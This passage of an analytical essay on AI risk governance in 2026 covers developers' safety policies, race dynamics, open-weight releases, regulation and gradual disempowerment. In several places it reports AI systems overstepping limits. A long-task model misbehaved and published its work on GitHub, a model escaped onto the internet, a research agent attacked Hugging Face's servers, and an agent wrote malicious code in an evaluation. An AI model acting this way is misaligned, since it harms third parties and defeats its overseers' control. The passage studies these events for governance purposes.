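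Internal use is harder to contain because staff need the model to do real work. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack, its source code and parts of its infrastructure at this stage. OpenAI describes the move to internal use as a major change in risk, so it first tests how the model behaves and how easily staff can monitor it. It then keeps monitoring everything the model does.

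OpenAI relies more on alignment at this stage, although it says that alignment alone can't yet prevent harm reliably during research. The extra tests partly explain this greater reliance. But the long-task model had also passed the tests for its stage when it began to misbehave, so the company still depends on noticing new kinds of failure while they are small.

### How far small harms can reassure

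So far the known harms have been small compared with the catastrophes people fear. AISI and Anthropic found little or no lasting damage in their cases, and OpenAI and Hugging Face survived the July attack. This fits LeCun's view that engineers learn from accidents.

A run of minor incidents doesn't show that later failures will be recoverable. If one incident in ten were serious, there would still be about a 35% chance that ten in a row were all minor. Later incidents will also involve more capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the incidents so far all happened in the period they call "Before", when no AI could have taken over even if it had tried.

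The developers' own precautions didn't limit the harm in either case. In AISI's test, the software project refused the malicious code, independently of the evaluators' controls. In September, the agent was seeking an answer to a research question, and a chatbot couldn't do much damage by supplying one. Neither case is therefore good evidence that the developers' precautions would limit a worse harm. A more skilled model might write malicious code that a maintainer couldn't recognise.

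Stopping a model also doesn't always undo what it has done. OpenAI quickly closed the entry that its long-task model had published on GitHub, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries in the contest drew on the method. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a rival company, submitted one of them after finding the OpenAI model's work online. Nobody was hurt, because the method was a better way to train a small language model, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous method either, such as a new way to attack hospitals.

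## Competition and thresholds that no single developer controls

A developer that tests its newest model well may find it close to a dangerous threshold and be able to stop. Stopping keeps the threshold from being crossed only if no other developer is about to reach it. By 2026 the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had written down what they might do if a rival went ahead with weaker safeguards.

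### How a promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. However, under the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger.

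Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, made this exception its main structure. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and, separately, what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

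The lists differ most for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. On the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a powerful state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, for its part, plans to run ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish reports. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could take all of them and still fall short of the industry standard.

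The company's main reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others that a model was dangerous. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, reported that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

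A calculation shows why the argument is both tempting and dangerous. Suppose five developers each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 9.6%. If one stops, the combined risk falls only to 7.8%, so each developer can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place. But if all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 9.6%. Any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can also make the argument, and most companies probably believe this.

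Anthropic limited its own use of this reasoning. If the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to risks that competitors impose anyway, it must publish what it knows about those competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must join the chief executive in approving the risk report.

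The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers overtook it, had "not yet arisen". A promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before finding out how hard that would be. But nobody could have relied on a promise the company already expected to break, and Anthropic was at least open about the change.

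### What the appendix on competitors requires

An appendix to the policy lists the cases in which Anthropic still makes commitments that depend on its rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
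| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

No row covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the case that worries people most. Both promises to delay stop applying if even one competitor is careless. Even if every rival is careful, Anthropic needs strong evidence of it. With five rivals and an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, the promise in the middle row would apply only about a third of the time.

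Readers noticed that the new policy seemed to leave Anthropic little room to pause on its own. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, goes a little further, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. A policy that forbade pausing alone would be much worse, but in three years the wording had changed from a commitment to pause to a commitment to consider pausing.

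OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a clause for the same problem. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

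The clause makes sense if attackers can switch to the weakest model, because strong safeguards elsewhere then do little good. But it lets the most careless developer set the level of protection for everyone. If that developer blocked 40% of dangerous requests, a rival that had been blocking 95% could drop to 45% and still be more protective. The wording may change, because Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

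### A race in which caution loses

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how competition affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model has five parts:

1. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, M.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first.
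4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it would be no happier with a rival's safe AI than with a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader's safety level depends on e. If e is 1, the trailing team will give up all its precautions if that lets it win. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of only 0.3 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the trailing team would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3, which gives it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options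 have an expected value of 0.3, so the trailing team has no reason to lower its safety level to win.

The next table gives the chance of disaster in their model when e is 1 and M is 2.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Adding teams increases the danger because a team's precautions matter only if that team wins. Each of two evenly matched teams wins half the time, but each of ten wins only a tenth of the time, so precautions become less attractive compared with speed. Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

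Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities also increases the danger. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to drop its precautions to catch up, and two teams that know they are level drive each other to take fewer precautions. In the table, this effect is large with two teams and very small with ten.

Developers still have a reason to share some information. The teams in the model can't make agreements, but real developers can, and they need some information to check that others are keeping them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to publish how one measure of its models' progress has changed over time, so that companies could use it to judge when a model reaches a shared threshold. Publishing this might make a race closer, but developers may not reach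 an agreement without something like it.

The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies have overtaken each other many times. It assumes that precautions only slow a team down, though customers may pay for a safer product, and that teams choose a safety level once, without seeing any accidents along the way. The numbers in the table are therefore not forecasts, but a larger lead does seem to give a team more room for caution. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months.

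### One developer is enough

Even without a race, a large number of developers makes it likely that somebody will go ahead. Suppose that n developers each reach a dangerous threshold, and that each independently has a 10% chance of continuing anyway. The chance that at least one continues is

1 − 0.9^n,

which is about 41% for five developers and 65% for ten. If five developers face the same choice with three models in a row, the chance is about 79%. Each of them is fairly cautious, since it stops nine times out of ten, but the group isn't.

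Real developers are more likely to make the same decision than if they decided independently, because they use similar tests and see similar evidence. Suppose that half the time the evidence is alarming and each developer has only a 2% chance of continuing, while the other half of the time it is reassuring and the chance is 18%. Each developer's average chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of ten continues is about 52%, compared with 65% if they decided independently. If all ten always made the same decision, it would be 10%.

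Competition works in the other direction, because when one developer continues, the others have more reason to follow, and the clauses in both companies' policies allow them to. The 10% then applies only to the first decision, and later developers are more likely to continue. A law that applied to every developer would also make their decisions less independent, but it would do so by stopping them together.

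Developers also make honest mistakes. If ten companies estimate the danger of the same step and their errors vary, the company most likely to go ahead is the one with the lowest estimate, which may also be the one that is most wrong. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no company is greedy or reckless, so a developer has reason to treat its rivals' hesitation as evidence that its own tests may understate the danger.

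The damage one developer can do depends on the threshold. If a hosted model turns out to be helping attackers, its developer can withdraw it. A single decision to go ahead is most worrying when it can't be undone.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Releasing an open-weight model is a decision the developer can't reverse, because the copies can't be recalled. People can fine-tune those copies to remove refusals, and later improvements in scaffolding make every copy more capable.

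Open-weight models usually arrive months after closed ones with the same abilities. In late 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. The best open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, so Amodei's figure of six to 12 months for Chinese models is a more recent but rougher estimate of the gap. He runs a company that competes with them, and the lag differs between programming, biology and other fields, so a single number can't describe it.

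According to EM360Tech (2026), Anthropic warned in June 2026 that other companies could have models as capable as its Mythos between December 2026 and June 2027, possibly without strong enough safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's restrictions on who can use Mythos are therefore best understood as a way to gain time, and their value depends largely on whether defenders use that time to repair their software.

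The lag gives the stepwise argument some support, because a hosted model usually comes first and people get some experience with its level of ability while a company can still switch it off. If Mythos leads to a wave of attacks that defenders can't handle, other developers can see this before they release anything similar with open weights. They would still have to decide to hold back, and the 1 − 0.9^n calculation applies to them too.

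Followers also depend partly on leaders, because developers sometimes train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. A leader that keeps a model private may therefore delay the open-weight versions as well, so its caution can have an effect beyond its own share of the market. Open weights also have benefits, because outside researchers can study the model and defenders can run it on their own computers. The problem is limited to models whose dangerous abilities would still matter after the world has had a few months to prepare.

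### Costly restraint

The race model predicts that companies will cut safety when they compete, but in 2026 the leaders also chose to slow down. OpenAI paused parts of its training in September after a model escaped onto the internet. In November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model from that month until at least January to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In this respect, Anthropic's delay was a better example of a gate than OpenAI's pause.

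Amodei also described earlier delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had held back the general release of new models because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of another model while it improved its monitoring. These decisions lost the company some revenue and part of its lead, so they are stronger evidence than a policy document.

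But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market. Perhaps investors thought that a company able to wait six weeks must be comfortably ahead, or that safer models would sell better. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions unconfirmed rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might also have moved the price. One day of trading isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but it does suggest that a short delay can do a company less harm than the race model assumes.

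*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how one company's caution might spread. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei, its chief executive, asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

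Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others both to copy its safety practices and to build superintelligence faster. This is a bad trade if the best practices are still far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

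The waiting period that Anthropic announced at the same time gives some idea of how cautious it thinks it can be on its own. Amodei wants a rule that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of what the company thinks everyone should do. That is still better than no wait, and it sets a condition on internal use, which most earlier rules did not.

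Staff can also restrain a company. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Companies need these people and could find it hard to release a model over their objections. But a model that never reaches the public can still help build its successor. If staff block a model's release but not its internal use, outsiders will see no new products while the developer's capabilities keep rising.

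Fear of lawsuits is another restraint. Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees. One reason is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion. This gap grows with the size of the disaster, which makes liability a weaker deterrent against larger ones.

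### What governments can require

Regulation could reduce the risk from a race between developers. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, if a regulator made every team keep its safety level at 0.9 or higher, the chance of disaster would be at most 10%, because no team could win with a lower level. This would hold however many teams took part and whatever they knew about each other. The rule would have to cover every team that could win, and someone would have to be able to measure safety.

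The companies have begun to ask for something like this. Amodei wants to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on computing power because it rewards developers for making their models safer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each agreed level. OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, which is the same collective-action argument Anthropic makes. OpenAI hasn't specified where the first level would be or how a developer would prove it was ready to pass it.

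Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suggested a coordinated pause in June, but only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The delay in November is some evidence against this view, though it lasted only six weeks.

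Even sincere companies would have trouble carrying out such a pause. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, a pause would need a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, an agreed definition of going too fast, and a body with the authority to call a halt, none of which existed in June.

The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, but losing access to the EU market could cost much more.

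Lawyers disagree about how far these powers apply to a developer's internal work. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers what agents do during internal tests. If they are right, the Commission could act against a flawed product but perhaps not over the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

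But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test that reaches another company's servers. OpenAI already accepts that its legal duties don't end at release. The framework it uses to comply with the Act and Californian law covers some internal uses of its models, where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight. A court may eventually have to decide how far the exemption goes, which matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release.

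Arrangements in the United States are mostly voluntary. In June President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the commitments as four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

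External audits could provide some of the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's appendix requires. But the accord does not bind Chinese developers, who release the best open-weight models.

The American government can also act quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns but didn't define them. The order shows that a government can restrict a model that is already in use. But because nobody had announced a threshold in advance, other developers couldn't learn from the order which step to avoid.

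### Thresholds crossed by many decisions together

In the cases so far, an identifiable company takes each dangerous step by training or releasing a model, and one can ask whether it should have. Many lakes turn murky without any such step. Suppose the model lake turns murky at a phosphorus load of 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day, and a hundred farms each add 0.04, for a total of 4.0. If one farm stops, the load is 3.96 and the lake still turns murky. Eight farms have to stop together to prevent that. If they wait until the lake has turned murky, 68 have to stop to clear it, because the load has to fall to 1.3.

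The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that AI could threaten humanity in a similar way. She contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society over years. Manipulation erodes trust, attacks make infrastructure less secure, surveillance spreads and jobs become less stable. These harms make each other worse, because people who don't trust the news are easier to manipulate, and a government that has lost public trust finds it harder to respond to an attack. Eventually the society collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

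In terms of tipping theory, the accumulated harms move the system closer to its threshold and slow its recovery, and then noise tips it. A developer's tests would probably miss this because they measure whether a model can help with an attack. The danger here depends on how close the society already is to the threshold, so two identical models released five years apart could have very different effects.

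Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a quieter route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, these institutions need people less and have weaker reasons to look after them.

They compare this with states that live on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil instead of taxes often pays less attention to what its citizens want. Suppose that taxes on wages provide half of a country's revenue today and 5% after most companies have replaced their staff with AI. A general strike would ruin the government today, but after the change it would barely reduce revenue. No model needs to deceive anyone or seize power for this to happen. Each company may have had good reasons to replace its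 staff, and one that refused would lose business to those that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues think the changes would reinforce each other across different parts of society. Companies that profit from AI would have more money to influence laws and culture, and the new laws and attitudes would make it easier to replace people. This kind of feedback gives a lake its tipping point, but no one knows whether it is strong enough to create one here. People might instead lose influence steadily, just as algae seem to increase with nutrients in many real lakes.

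One objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that societies repair themselves. Suppose AI does 3 units of damage a year to a country's institutions, and people repair a tenth of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at 30 units, where repairs match new damage. If collapse begins at 50, the country is safe however long this continues, so slow accumulation alone is not enough for a disaster. But if new damage doubles to 6 units a year, the total rises towards 60 and passes 50 after about eleven years. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends on the rate of repair, which nobody has measured for a whole society.

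Another objection is that people would notice and resist. They would still have votes and property, and AI systems that do what their users want could help them defend both. Johnson describes the American midterm elections of November 2026 as partly defined by a voter backlash against AI and data centres, which suggests that this feedback still works. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that a vote matters less when the government no longer depends on the voters, and that a country that slowed down would fall behind others. This reply seems to describe the pressures correctly, but it doesn't show that people couldn't overcome them, especially if they acted early, when only the equivalent of eight farms had to stop.

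The larger problem is that the existing gates apply to training, while this kind of threshold depends on decisions made elsewhere. A developer can stop a training run when a model becomes too good at cyberattacks, but it has no test for when a country has replaced too many of its workers, and stopping its next run wouldn't get those workers rehired. Thousands of companies and offices make the decisions that matter, and most of them will never train a model. Governments could watch for warning signs, such as a fall in the share of their revenue that comes from taxing wages, but they would still have to agree on how large a fall would require action.
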